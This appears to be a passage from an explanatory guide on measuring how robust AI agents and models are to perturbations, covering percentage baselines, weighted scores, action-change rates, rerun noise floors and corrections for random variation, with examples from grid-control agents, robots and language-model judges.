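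Dmitriev and colleagues found the same effect in a test that made links on MSN.com open in a new tab. The home page's average load time rose by 8.3% because users no longer had to press the back button to return to it, which removed many quick reloads from the average. They advise checking whether the number of cases behind an average has changed, and Higham and colleagues make this possible by printing the number of successful runs beside every result. The same check is useful for the consistency scores of Rabanser and colleagues, which measure how much an agent's costs vary between runs, using only successful runs.

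One way to avoid the problem is to use a metric that includes every run, such as the share of all runs that succeed within 30 seconds. In the bowl example, this share falls from 100% to 80%. Another way is to select cases by their unperturbed results. *D-GARA* (2025), a test of agents that operate apps through the screen, takes the tasks that an agent solved without interruptions and reports the share that it also solved with them. The interruptions can't affect which tasks are selected, but chance still can, so this share needs a second unperturbed run for comparison, as explained in the previous section.

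### A rise of 797%

Higham and colleagues also measured how much successful runs differed from each other, using the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the runs' distances from the median run. When the robot's starting position changed, this deviation rose by 797% for OpenVLA-OFT's gripper movement, while average gripper movement rose by 79.5%.

A small baseline can produce a rise as large as 797%. A reliable robot opens and closes its gripper by almost the same amount every time. If the total is usually about 16 cm and a typical run differs from it by 0.2 cm, a rise of 800% brings the spread to 1.8 cm, which is still only about a tenth of the total movement. The table of spreads contains only percentages, so a reader can't tell how much of the 797% comes from a small baseline. Giving both spreads in centimetres would show this. The percentage is also noisy, since 148 successful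 runs over ten tasks is about 15 per task.

Coarse measurement can also exaggerate changes in spread. The simulator records ten steps a second, so an increase of just one step, from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, raises the spread in duration by 50%.

### Standard deviations, tolerances and ranks

There are several alternatives to the percentage. With B for the unperturbed result and P for the perturbed one:

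- standardised difference = (P − B) / s, where s is the standard deviation between unperturbed runs of the same task
- share of tolerance used = 100 × (P − B) / (L − B), where L is the worst acceptable value
- rank = the system's place among all tested systems, from the smallest deterioration to the largest

Here they are for a hypothetical robot:

| | Duration | Jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|
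| Unperturbed | 10 s | 5.0 m/s³ | 16 cm |
| Perturbed | 11 s | 5.5 m/s³ | 20 cm |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.25 s | 0.5 m/s³ | 2 cm |
| Worst acceptable value | 20 s | 5.6 m/s³ | 36 cm |
| Percentage change | +10% | +10% | +25% |
| Standardised difference | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of tolerance used | 10% | 83% | 20% |
| Rank among ten robots | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |

Gripper movement has the largest percentage change, duration has the largest standardised difference, and jerk is closest to its limit. The ranks show no difference between the three.

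The standardised difference doesn't need a true zero, because adding a constant to every result changes neither the difference nor the standard deviation. It can therefore be used for rewards when all episodes have the same length. But like Cohen's h, it measures how unusual a change is, not how much it matters. Duration has the worst result here only because the robot's times normally vary so little. If the robot took exactly 10 seconds every time, the standard deviation would be zero and the standardised difference would be undefined.

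Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials that used different questionnaires. Johnston, Patrick and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses*, recommend against reporting standard deviations alone, because few doctors or patients can interpret them and because a treatment looks more effective in trials whose patients are very similar. In their example, 34 trials compared the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo. The drug lowered depression scores by 0.31 standard deviations, which is small by the usual rule of thumb and only 0.38 of the smallest difference that patients, on average, consider important. Yet the researchers estimate that 11 more patients in every 100 improved by an important amount.

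That last figure also shows a problem with tolerances, because an average can be well within its limit while some runs exceed it. Testers should also count those runs. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of training methods and tests for robust agents, does this for a robot arm that opens a drawer. It sets a limit of 20 per episode on a score for joint strain and measures safety as the share of episodes that stay within that limit.

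The share of tolerance is the most helpful of these scales for deciding whether to use a system, because it depends on what the user can accept. It also needs no inversion for metrics where higher is better. If an agent normally survives 1,000 steps and the minimum is 900, a fall to 950 uses 50% of the tolerance. A baseline close to the limit gives large percentages, but these correctly reflect how little room there is for the metric to worsen. If the unperturbed system is already past the limit, the formula makes no sense, and the result to report is that the system misses the limit even without perturbation.

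The difficulty is that somebody has to set the limits. Tjhay and colleagues leave this to future work, in which they want to work with decision-makers to choose thresholds for judging whether an AI system is safe to operate.

Ranks don't require choosing limits, but they discard the size of every gap. They also depend on which other robots are included. Suppose robot A is better than robot B on duration and B is better than A on jerk, so each has an average rank of 1.5. Then a third robot is added that is the slowest of all but falls between them on jerk. B still averages 1.5, but A's average worsens to 2, although neither robot's results have changed.

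### What a combined score assumes

A combined score needs weights as well as a common scale. In a weighted average, a loss of one point on a metric with weight w₁ cancels a gain of w₁/w₂ points on a metric with weight w₂. Equal weights assume that a point is worth the same on every metric. If the grid agent's reward and survival are both at 95% under the gradient-based distortions and its reward per action is at 120%, the equally weighted average is 103%, so the distortions would appear to have helped even though they lowered both reward and survival.

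Results from Higham and colleagues show how much can depend on the weights. On another of their task sets, moving the camera had these effects:

| | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | +5.0% | +10.4% |
| Mean jerk of the hand | +19.9% | +5.2% |
| Total gripper movement | −1.6% | +43.0% |
| Average with equal weights | +7.8% | +19.5% |
| Average with 70% of the weight on jerk, 15% on each of the others | +14.4% | +11.7% |

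With equal weights, π0.5 changed less. A factory owner concerned mainly with wear could choose the second set of weights and prefer VLANeXt. The paper doesn't calculate an average like this, and its separate columns are more useful to readers who prefer either set of weights.

Scores on the same scale of 0 to 100 can still mean different things. Chen and colleagues rescale each task's scores using a fixed, published pair of reference scores. A score of 100 is an expert policy's score on a hopping robot, the highest possible reward on a reaching task, and what an ordinary trained agent normally achieves on a pushing task. A fall from 100 to 90 can therefore mean that an agent is slightly short of perfect or that it is doing worse than an ordinary one, and an average over tasks treats these as equal.

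Some benchmarks weight their measures unequally. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business planning problems, scores three parts of the work from 0 to 5 and weights them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. By default, a task counts as a success if the total is above 3. An agent with full marks on the first two parts and zero on the third gets 3.75, so it passes. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests how language models behave in games with partly conflicting interests, gives each measure a weight for its importance and can add another for its reliability. Readers can dispute the weights when they are explicit, but a strong result on one measure can still hide a bad result on another.

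The same is true of tolerances. The hypothetical robot used 10%, 83% and 20% of its three tolerances, which average 38%. A robot that used 113% of the tolerance for jerk and none of the other two would have the same average, even though it exceeds the jerk limit. Reporting the largest of the three shares would show that the limit was exceeded.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason. The score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and they invite users to choose other weights. For instance, someone who wants an agent for creative work may not care whether it follows the same steps every time. Safety has its own score:

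safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted scores in an average, that 1% would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would make up for it. The researchers therefore set a hard constraint that safety must not deteriorate. Microsoft's experimenters similarly use guardrail metrics, such as page loading time. These don't count towards the success of a new feature, but a large deterioration can stop its release.

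However, the safety score is itself an average, so serious violations in 1% of tasks and minor ones in 4% both give 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues also count the violations at each level of severity in their customer-service tests, and anyone worried about a rare disaster should look at those counts.

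## Why can an action-change rate not be divided by its baseline?

Testers can work out a success rate or a survival time from a single run, so an unperturbed run gives them a baseline. The action-change rate always needs two sets of choices, because it is the share of decisions at which the perturbed system chooses differently from the unperturbed one. If a_t is the system's choice at step t without the perturbation, a′_t is its choice with the perturbation, and T is the number of steps compared, then

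action-change rate = (1/T) × Σ 1[a′_t ≠ a_t]

The indicator 1[…] is 1 when the two choices differ and 0 when they are the same, so the sum counts the changed choices.

To get a baseline, a tester would have to compare the unperturbed run with itself. Every term is then 1[a_t ≠ a_t], which is 0. The baseline is therefore zero for every system, good or bad, and the percentage is undefined. Subtracting the baseline is possible but leaves the rate as it was. (Two separate unperturbed runs may disagree, but that is a measurement of the system's randomness.)

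Reporting agreement instead of change avoids dividing by zero but adds no information. An unperturbed run agrees with itself at 100% of steps, so the percentage of baseline is 100% minus the action-change rate. The most damaging attacks in the grid study changed 53.4 of every 1,000 choices, which is 94.7% agreement. In a chart where survival is below 30%, a bar at 94.7% would misleadingly suggest that the attacks hardly affected the agent's decisions.

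The same measure exists for systems that produce text or code. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) tested a program that translates COBOL, an old business language, into Java. They altered the COBOL in ways that kept its meaning, such as changing the spacing or renaming variables, and ran 12 yes-or-no checks on each translation. On average, an alteration had a 29% chance of changing the result of at least one check. In their sample table, the row for the original code has a dash instead of a change value, because there is nothing to compare it with. They point out that the chance of some change rises with the number of checks, so the 29% applies only to these 12.

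### The changed actions in the grid study

In their separate table, Tjhay and colleagues report how often the agent's actions changed and how similar each changed action was to the one it replaced:

| Perturbation | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity per changed action |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, from mildest to most severe | 6.1 to 33.7 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Gradient-based distortions | 1.7 | 0.240 |
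| Learned attacks | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The similarity score has no baseline either, because an unperturbed run contains no changed actions to average.

The gradient-based distortions changed fewer actions than even the mildest random faults, and the replacement actions were more like the originals. Under the random faults, the replacements had almost nothing in common with the originals. This may be because a false reading made the agent act when it would otherwise have done nothing, and doing nothing shares no switching operations with any action.

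### Which steps to count

A raw count of changed actions depends on how long the system runs. Suppose the undisturbed grid agent survives 8,000 steps, and that it survives 85% as long under the most severe random faults and 30% as long under the learned attacks:

| Perturbation | Steps survived | Changes per 1,000 steps | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe random faults | 6,800 | 33.7 | 229 |
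| Learned attacks | 2,400 | 53.4 | 128 |

The random faults look almost twice as disruptive by total changes only because the grid lasted longer, so the agent made more decisions that could change. Dividing by the number of decisions compared corrects for this, just as epidemiologists divide cases by exposure, such as the number of years for which they observed people.

Dividing by the number of steps doesn't correct for differences in what happens during those steps. If lines are overloaded shortly before a blackout, emergencies make up a larger share of a short episode, and the agent has more to decide in an emergency. This could explain part of the difference between 53.4 and 33.7.

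Steps are also a poor measure of exposure when the agent does nothing at most of them. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes grid agents that leave the network alone while every line is below 90% of its capacity, except to reconnect a line that has dropped out. The improved versions may also restore the original layout when every line is below 80%. At all other steps below the 90% threshold, a fixed rule makes the agents do nothing, so a perturbation can change the choice only if it makes a line appear to exceed the threshold. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* notes that there is no general rule for setting such a threshold. Two agents with the same neural network but different thresholds could therefore have quite different change rates per step.

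The results from Tjhay and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how seldom their agent acts. Under the gradient-based distortions, reward per action rose to over 120% of baseline. If reward and survival fell by about the same percentage, the agent acted at least a sixth less often per step than usual. But the distortions changed only 1.7 choices per 1,000 steps, so a sixth of the agent's usual actions can't be much more than that, and it normally acts at most about 10 times per 1,000 steps. The most severe random faults changed 33.7 choices per 1,000 steps, so most of those changes were probably actions at steps where the agent would otherwise have done nothing.

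An action-change rate has at least three reasonable denominators. Suppose an agent runs for 8,000 steps and faults occur at 800 of them. It would normally act at 80 steps, but with the faults it acts at 140. The faults change 120 choices, all at steps with a fault, and leave 40 actions unchanged.

| Denominator | Number of steps | Action-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 8,000 | 1.5% |
| Steps with a fault | 800 | 15% |
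| Steps at which the agent acts, with or without the faults | 160 | 75% |

An operator who wants to know how many unusual actions to expect in a month needs the rate over all steps. The rate over steps with a fault measures how sensitive the agent is to a single fault, which matters when comparing tests with different numbers of faults. In the grid study, the rise from 6.1 to 33.7 could come entirely from more frequent faults, with each fault no more likely to change a decision. But dividing by steps with a fault misses delayed effects, such as when the agent remembers a false reading and acts on it later.

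The 75% measures how much of the agent's work changed and leaves out the thousands of idle steps. Its denominator must include steps at which the agent acts only because of the fault. Otherwise, the 120 changes would be divided by the 80 normal actions, giving 150%, and a share can't exceed 100%.

### The same state or two separate episodes

Testers can obtain the two choices that the formula compares at step t in different ways. In same-state counting, they give the agent both the true and the perturbed data at each step, record both choices, and carry out one of them. Every change is then a direct effect of the perturbation. In separate-episode counting, they run one episode with the perturbation and one without, and compare the choices made at the same step number. After the first difference, the two agents may face different situations, where choosing differently may be the right response.

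Even a small delay can make methods of comparing action sequences give very different results. Suppose an agent normally takes actions A, B, C, D, E, and a perturbation makes it take X, A, B, C, D, E instead. Comparing the first five steps of each episode gives an action-change rate of 100%, although the agent took all its normal actions in the same order. Edit distance handles this case better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, which here is 1, or 17% of the longer sequence's length.

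Episodes can diverge quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen at the start of a task and ran the agent again. One step later, the two runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found similar divergence between repeated runs without any perturbation. Agreement between runs of a Llama model fell from 38% at step 1 to 13% at step 3.

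*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) used both kinds of comparison on agents that fix software bugs. The experiment stopped each agent partway through a task, rebuilt its working environment by rerunning all its commands, restored its message history, and let a different language model continue. In the same-state comparison, the next action differed from the original in 55% of these swaps. The full sequences of remaining actions had an average edit distance of 61% to 94%, depending on which model took over and how early. Some of this divergence was ordinary randomness, because runs that continued with the same model also diverged.

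The grid study's formula compares the agent's actions with and without the perturbation, but it doesn't show whether the actions are compared in the same state or across two separate episodes. Same-state counting was possible, because the perturbations changed only the data that reached the agent. The low change rates could come from either method, because an agent that does nothing at most steps will usually take the same action in both episodes, even if the episodes have reached very different states.

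Same-state counting is better for measuring how easily a perturbation changes a decision, but testers still have to choose the states. Using states from the unperturbed run tests every perturbation on the same decisions, which removes the problem of unequal survival. Using states from the perturbed run also shows how the agent decides after earlier mistakes have damaged the grid. Separate episodes show the total effect on behavior, including the effects of earlier mistakes. Reporting when the first difference between the episodes occurred helps, because everything after it reflects both the perturbation and the changed situation.

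### Random policies

Some agents choose at random from a set of probabilities. Comparing one random choice with another would then count changes that have nothing to do with the perturbation. Testers who know the probabilities can compare those instead, using the total variation distance:

W = ½ × Σ |π(a) − π′(a)|

Here π(a) is the probability of action a without the perturbation, π′(a) is its probability with it, and the sum covers all actions available in that state. Suppose an agent normally reroutes power with probability 70% and waits with probability 30%, and a perturbation makes both probabilities 50%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the perturbation has moved 20 percentage points of probability from rerouting to waiting. Two actions sampled independently, one from each condition, would differ 50% of the time, but two sampled independently from the unperturbed agent would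 already differ 42% of the time.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto et al., 2022) uses this distance to study how agents change during training. In its experiments, a common type of Atari-playing agent changed its preferred action in about 10% of states after a single training update. If an agent always picks the action it rates highest, the distance in each state is 1 if that action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average over states is the action-change rate. The distance between an unperturbed policy and itself is still zero, so it can't serve as a divisor either.

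The distance does limit how much damage a perturbation can do, as *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) proves for agents whose final score is between 0 and 1. If the distance is at most 0.01 at every step, whatever happened earlier, the average score after 50 steps can change by at most 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. Over the thousands of steps in a grid episode, the limit would be so close to 1 that it would rule out almost nothing.

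*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves a similar result for attacks on what an agent observes. The loss in expected total reward is at most the largest distance in any state multiplied by

2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward per step)

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1, the multiplier is about 19,800, although the total reward can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore useful only if the distance is below about 0.5% in every state. For an agent without randomness, one changed choice makes the largest distance 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Both results give upper limits, so a high change rate doesn't prove that the perturbation did any harm.

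### Continuous and structured actions

The indicator is also too strict for a robot whose motor commands are precise numbers. A command to move 10.01 cm instead of 10.00 cm counts as a change, so the rate may be close to 100% under almost any perturbation. Testers can instead report the average distance between the two commands in centimetres, or count only differences above a stated tolerance. Text commands have the same problem in Gonuguntla's edit distance, which compares them exactly, so two ways of typing the same command count as different actions.

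*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded distance for agents that write messages and call tools. It compares the two actions with a language model trained to recognise whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The distance is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. Calling the same tool with equivalent arguments should therefore count as no change. This removes the effect of differences in wording, but the result depends on another model's judgment, and most unclear cases receive the same 0.5.

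If similarity is scored from 0 to 1, a tester can multiply the change rate by 1 minus the similarity to account for both how often actions change and how much. If the grid study's score uses that range, the results are 1.3 per 1,000 steps for the gradient-based distortions, 33.5 for the most severe random faults and 52.1 for the learned attacks. These are close to the plain change rates because even the highest similarity, 0.240, is low.

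### Whether a change does harm

A changed action can be just as good as the original. Lehna and colleagues compared a rule-based grid agent with one trained by reinforcement learning. The two often sent power through different parts of the network, but their scores on the competition's scale, 48.90 and 49.12, were not significantly different statistically. Schaul and colleagues list several ways this can happen in games, such as when moving has no effect while a character is falling, or when going up then left leads to the same place as going left then up. Late in training on Pong, each update still changed about 5% of their agents' preferred actions, although performance had stopped changing.

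Some decisions also matter much more than others. *CARL* (2025) studied an agent that answers questions by searching and reading web pages. The researchers had the agent choose again at individual states and measured how much the outcome varied. In over half of the states, the choice had almost no effect. In around 10%, it mattered a lot, and the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. A perturbation that changes 5% of decisions could therefore be harmless or ruin nearly every task, depending on which decisions it changes.

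The grid results suggest something similar. With the survival figures assumed above, the learned attacks changed only 1.6 times as many actions per step as the most severe random faults, but shortened the episode by 70%, compared with 15% for the faults. The attacker learned when and how to attack, so its changes probably came at worse moments, though it may also have caused worse actions.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much a decision matters by the average reward lost if random actions replace the agent's choices for a given number of steps. In Pong, this loss is small when the ball is far away because the agent has time to correct its position. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) instead estimates the worst loss that a small change to a robot's action could cause. This worst case is more relevant than the average to deliberate attacks,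 but less relevant to random faults.

Some changes are improvements. In the COBOL study, one alteration to the line breaks after sentences often changed whether the Java code was valid under the language's rules. Most of these changes were from invalid to valid, yet the measure counts them as a lack of robustness. Ackerman and colleagues defend this by noting that valid code can still be a very bad translation.

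It is therefore helpful to split the action-change rate into three parts:

action-change rate = harmful changes + helpful changes + neutral changes

with each part divided by the same number of decisions. This is easiest when every answer is either right or wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of the same language model on 1,000 mathematics problems, using five versions of each. The average scores were 74.28% and 73.70%, only 0.58 percentage points apart. But 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong between the two methods and 8.54% from wrong to right. Compression changes the model and not its inputs, but the same split works for a perturbation.

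Singh's split leaves out neutral changes, such as replacing one wrong answer with another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why these are common in multiple-choice tests. With four options, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but a wrong answer that changes to a random other option is still wrong two times in three.

For each decision that an agent changes, a tester can continue the episode from the same state with both the original and the new choice, then compare the outcomes. A change is harmful if the outcome is worse by more than a stated margin, helpful if it is better by more than that margin, and neutral otherwise. In random environments, the tester has to run several continuations for each choice. In Grid2Op, the tester can instead simulate each action's effect on the next step, which takes less computation. If the original choice would leave the busiest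 line at 85% of capacity and the new one would push it to 104%, the change is harmful. Lehna and colleagues warn that this simulation relies on forecasts and isn't fully accurate. It also misses problems that appear later.

In the following invented example, two perturbations change the same number of actions but deserve very different responses:

| Changes per 1,000 decisions | Harmful | Helpful | Neutral | Total |
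|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 2 | 3 | 35 | 40 |
| Perturbation B | 25 | 1 | 14 | 40 |

Perturbation B clearly needs attention. Perturbation A may still matter if its two harmful changes cause blackouts, so testers should report the size of the losses as well as their number. The outcome measure must also be able to show harm. Only five of Gonuguntla's 358 model swaps changed whether the agent fixed the bug, three for the better and two for the worse, but the original agents fixed at most 3% of the bugs, so there were hardly any successes to lose.

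## What should an action-change rate be compared with?

The action-change rate between two unperturbed runs is often above zero, because many agents, especially those built on language models, choose differently when they get exactly the same input twice. If an agent changes 5% of its decisions on a plain rerun and 6% under a perturbation, the perturbation probably didn't cause most of the 6%.

The rate at which two unperturbed runs disagree is the rerun floor. To measure it, testers run the system several times without the perturbation and average over all pairs of runs. If the system chooses one action in k of R runs and another action in the rest, the share of pairs that disagree is

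k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2]

For example, if an agent chooses one action in 8 of 10 runs and another action in the other 2, 16 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 36%. The excess change rate is the action-change rate under the perturbation minus the rerun floor. For the agent with an action-change rate of 6% and a rerun floor of 5%, it is 1 percentage point.

For some systems, an action-change rate should be compared with zero. For example, a grid agent that always takes the action it rates highest, in a simulation with fixed random numbers, should repeat itself exactly. Any changed action is then an effect of the perturbation. Testers can check that the agent repeats itself by running it twice without the perturbation.

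### Why language models vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the way a server groups requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The server rounds each sum, so a different order can change the last digits. When two words are almost equally likely, that small change can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered 26 to a mathematics test question in three ordinary runs. Rane then turned on a setting that saves time by reusing earlier calculations and shouldn't affect the answer. The new text matched the old one for the first 46% of its characters, gained one extra word, and ended with 13.

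Rane also ran the model with routines that do the arithmetic in the same order however the server groups the requests. Reruns then produced identical text on all 3,380 tasks, and the model was only about 4% slower. People who use a model on a company's server usually can't choose such routines. In *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), temperature zero removed all disagreement between runs for three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but runs of a model on a company's server still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons.

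### How large the floor is

Researchers test medical agents for bias by changing a patient's described race, sex or insurance and counting how often the treatment changes. To measure how often decisions change anyway, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their main model ten times on 16 invented patients without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. Two runs disagreed on 8.7% of decisions on average. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which they had given the model no criteria. Across six models, the average disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Model size did not predict this rate, since the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest.

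Floors differ just as much among judge models, which compare two answers and pick the better one. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judge models repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature zero. On 5,000 comparisons from the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fortyfold difference on the same cloud platform. On a second benchmark, the rates were 0.24% and 9.71%. If rewording the questions changed 5.2% of both judges' verdicts, the rewording would account for nearly all of the changes for Haiku and almost none for Sonnet.

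A floor measured in one test doesn't apply to another either. The main model in the medical tests, with a floor of 8.7%, was also Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the software that ran it. But the tasks differed, and so did the settings, because the researchers couldn't set the temperature in the medical tests. Testers therefore need to measure the floor with their own tasks and settings.

Without a floor, meaning how often answers change when the same question is repeated, it is easy to mistake noise for a weakness. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested whether the order of the options in multiple-choice questions affects a model's answers. For all but one of the closed models it tested, reordering the options changed answers about as often as asking the same question again. The exception, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often after reordering.

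Published figures for self-disagreement also use different definitions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an average of 13.6% for two OpenAI judges at their default temperature, but this is the share of runs that differ from a judge's most common verdict. If a judge gives the less common of two verdicts in 13.6% of runs, two runs disagree 23.5% of the time (2 × 0.136 × 0.864). Other studies report the share of cases that ever change, which grows with the number of runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, that share was 12.5% over ten runs, although two runs disagreed on only 4.94% of verdicts. An action-change rate compares two runs, so its floor must be the rate at which two runs disagree.

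The floor must also count the same kind of change. When Rane restarted the model, 24.56% of the texts changed, but only 3.01% of the final answers did, and only 1.38% switched between right and wrong. If testers compare a multi-step agent's actions at the same states, they should measure the floor at the same states too. If they compare separate episodes, they should measure it over separate episodes, where it is usually much higher.

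### Rerunning against rewording

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured both kinds of change on 150 tasks in which a model must call the right software functions with the right inputs. They first ran three models ten times each at temperature zero. Only 1 (0.7%), 3 (2.0%) and 4 (2.7%) of the tasks ever changed between pass and fail. They then ran four versions of every task five times each, varying only details such as spacing, labels around the request, or an added reminder to use the functions.

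The paper reports that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but it compares unlike quantities. For rewording, it uses the standard deviation of changes in single tasks. For rerunning, it uses the standard deviation of changes in the average score over all 150 tasks, which is naturally much smaller. Even if rewording had no effect, this ratio would be about 12, the square root of 150, which is close to the ratio of 11 for Llama 3.3 70B.

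The published figures allow a fairer comparison. With pass-or-fail results, squaring the standard deviation of the changes in single tasks gives roughly the share of tasks that changed:

| Model | Tasks that ever changed in ten reruns | Two reruns disagree | Two wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 | 0.13% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 | 1.2% | 3.5% |

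Rewording clearly matters for the smaller Llama model and probably for Gemini. For the larger Llama model, two different wordings disagreed no more often than two identical runs. The disagreement rates between identical runs are based on very few tasks, so their exact values are uncertain.

Another of the paper's findings still holds after the recalculation. The smaller Llama model is more stable than the larger one on reruns but less stable under rewording. A low floor is therefore no evidence that a model is robust, and a tester who measured only reruns would choose the wrong Llama model for users who phrase their requests differently.

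### How many unperturbed runs are enough?

The floor is an estimate, and a single pair of runs can be misleading, as Rane's main experiment shows. It tested seven settings that make a model run faster or use less memory and would never change an answer if computers didn't round numbers. With the ordinary routines, each setting changed whether the answer was right on 1.47% to 1.78% of the 3,380 tasks. Restarting the model without changing any setting changed this on 1.38%.

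Three of the seven settings were statistically significantly above 1.38%, but so were two control runs in which Rane only shuffled the order of the requests. Requests reach a real server in a different order every day, so a floor that includes shuffling is the better reference. That floor was 1.72%, and none of the seven settings was significantly above it. By contrast, storing part of the model's working memory in a less precise number format changed 3.36% of results, about 1.65 points above the floor, although average accuracy moved by only 0.13 points.

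Rane compared three ordinary runs of the unchanged system in pairs. The two runs in each pair differed on 25 to 62 tasks, or 0.74% to 1.83%. As a check, Rane treated one run as if it came from a changed system and used the other two as the reference. Those two were the most similar pair, so the floor was only 0.74%. The third run then had an excess of 0.96 points and failed the test, although the system had not changed. Rane concludes that testers need at least three reference runs.

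Three runs are a minimum. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, started the same compressed model three times and compared its answers to 2,400 questions. The pairs differed on 4, 22 and 22 answers, so a tester with only the first pair would have underestimated the other two by more than a factor of five. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that two runs differed on 5.37% of 4,116 results, and noted that two runs can't show whether the server was behaving unusually during one of them.

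More tasks help too. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated their floor from four patients and got 13.6%, compared with 8.7% from sixteen.

The excess is an average, so it doesn't identify which changes the perturbation caused. To find out, testers can repeat individual cases. *JevOut* (2026), a study of added text that makes decision models choose wrongly, did this with 100 cases in which the added text had worked. In 97 of them, the same text produced the intended wrong decision in at least eight of ten repeats. Tests without the added text still gave correct decisions in most of these cases.

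### Correcting for changes that cancel

If an agent has only two choices, subtracting the floor can underestimate the effect of a perturbation. For example, if the perturbation changes a decision from yes to no and random variation changes it back, the tester sees no change.

Let f be the rerun floor and g the share of decisions that the perturbation reverses. If the two are independent, the tester observes a change whenever exactly one of them happens:

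observed rate = f(1 − g) + g(1 − f)

The first part covers decisions that only random variation reverses, and the second covers those that only the perturbation reverses. Solving for g gives

g = (observed rate − f) / (1 − 2f)

If the floor is 5% and the observed rate is 14%, g is 0.09/0.90, or 10%. Plain subtraction gives 9 points.

With many possible actions, a second change rarely restores the original action. If it never does, a decision stays the same only when neither random variation (rate f) nor the perturbation (rate g) changes it. The observed rate is then 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g), so g = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f).

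| | Floor 5%, observed 14% | Floor 20%, observed 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 9% | 12% |
| Correction for many actions | 9.5% | 15% |
| Correction for two actions | 10% | 20% |

The choice of correction hardly matters when the floor is low, but as the floor rises, the corrected result comes to depend heavily on assumptions that testers usually can't check. At a floor of 50%, the formula for two actions divides by zero, because an action that already changes at random half the time will still change half the time if the perturbation reverses it.

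### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that random variation is equally likely to affect every decision, including those that the perturbation reverses. In practice, random variation mostly affects close decisions. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's test, the original model gave its preferred answer a probability below 70% on 16% of the questions. But these questions accounted for at least 86% of the changes in each compressed version of their smaller model.

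Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, and 90 never vary while 10 are coin tosses. Two runs disagree on half of the coin tosses, so the floor is 5%. If a perturbation reverses 10 of the stable decisions, the observed rate is 15%. Subtracting the floor gives the correct 10%, while the formula for two actions gives 11%.

If both sources of change affect the same close decisions, even subtraction can give too low a figure. Blagojevich and Sunderland show this with two deliberate changes to one model. Moving it to different server software changed 8 of the 2,400 answers, and compressing it on the new software changed 51. If the two changes had affected unrelated questions, together they would have changed about 59 answers, but they changed only 47. Compression must have changed at least 6 of the first 8 answers again, in several cases back to the original.

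The formula also assumes that a perturbation either reverses a decision completely or leaves it alone. Often it only makes one choice somewhat more likely. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive what happens then for a yes-or-no decision:

observed rate = (f₀ + f₁)/2 + δ²

Here f₀ is the floor without the perturbation, f₁ is the floor with it, and δ is the change in the probability of "yes". Because δ is squared, a shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 percentage point to the expected change rate.

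For example, a medical agent sends a certain patient to intensive care in 60% of runs, and in 70% when the description mentions a different type of insurance. The floor is 48% without the change and 42% with it. The expected change rate is the average of the two floors, 45%, plus the squared difference between the 60% and 70% rates, 1%, which makes 46%. Subtracting the original floor of 48% gives −2 points, yet the agent now sends 10 more of every 100 such patients to intensive care. A change rate at or below the floor does not prove that the perturbation had no effect.

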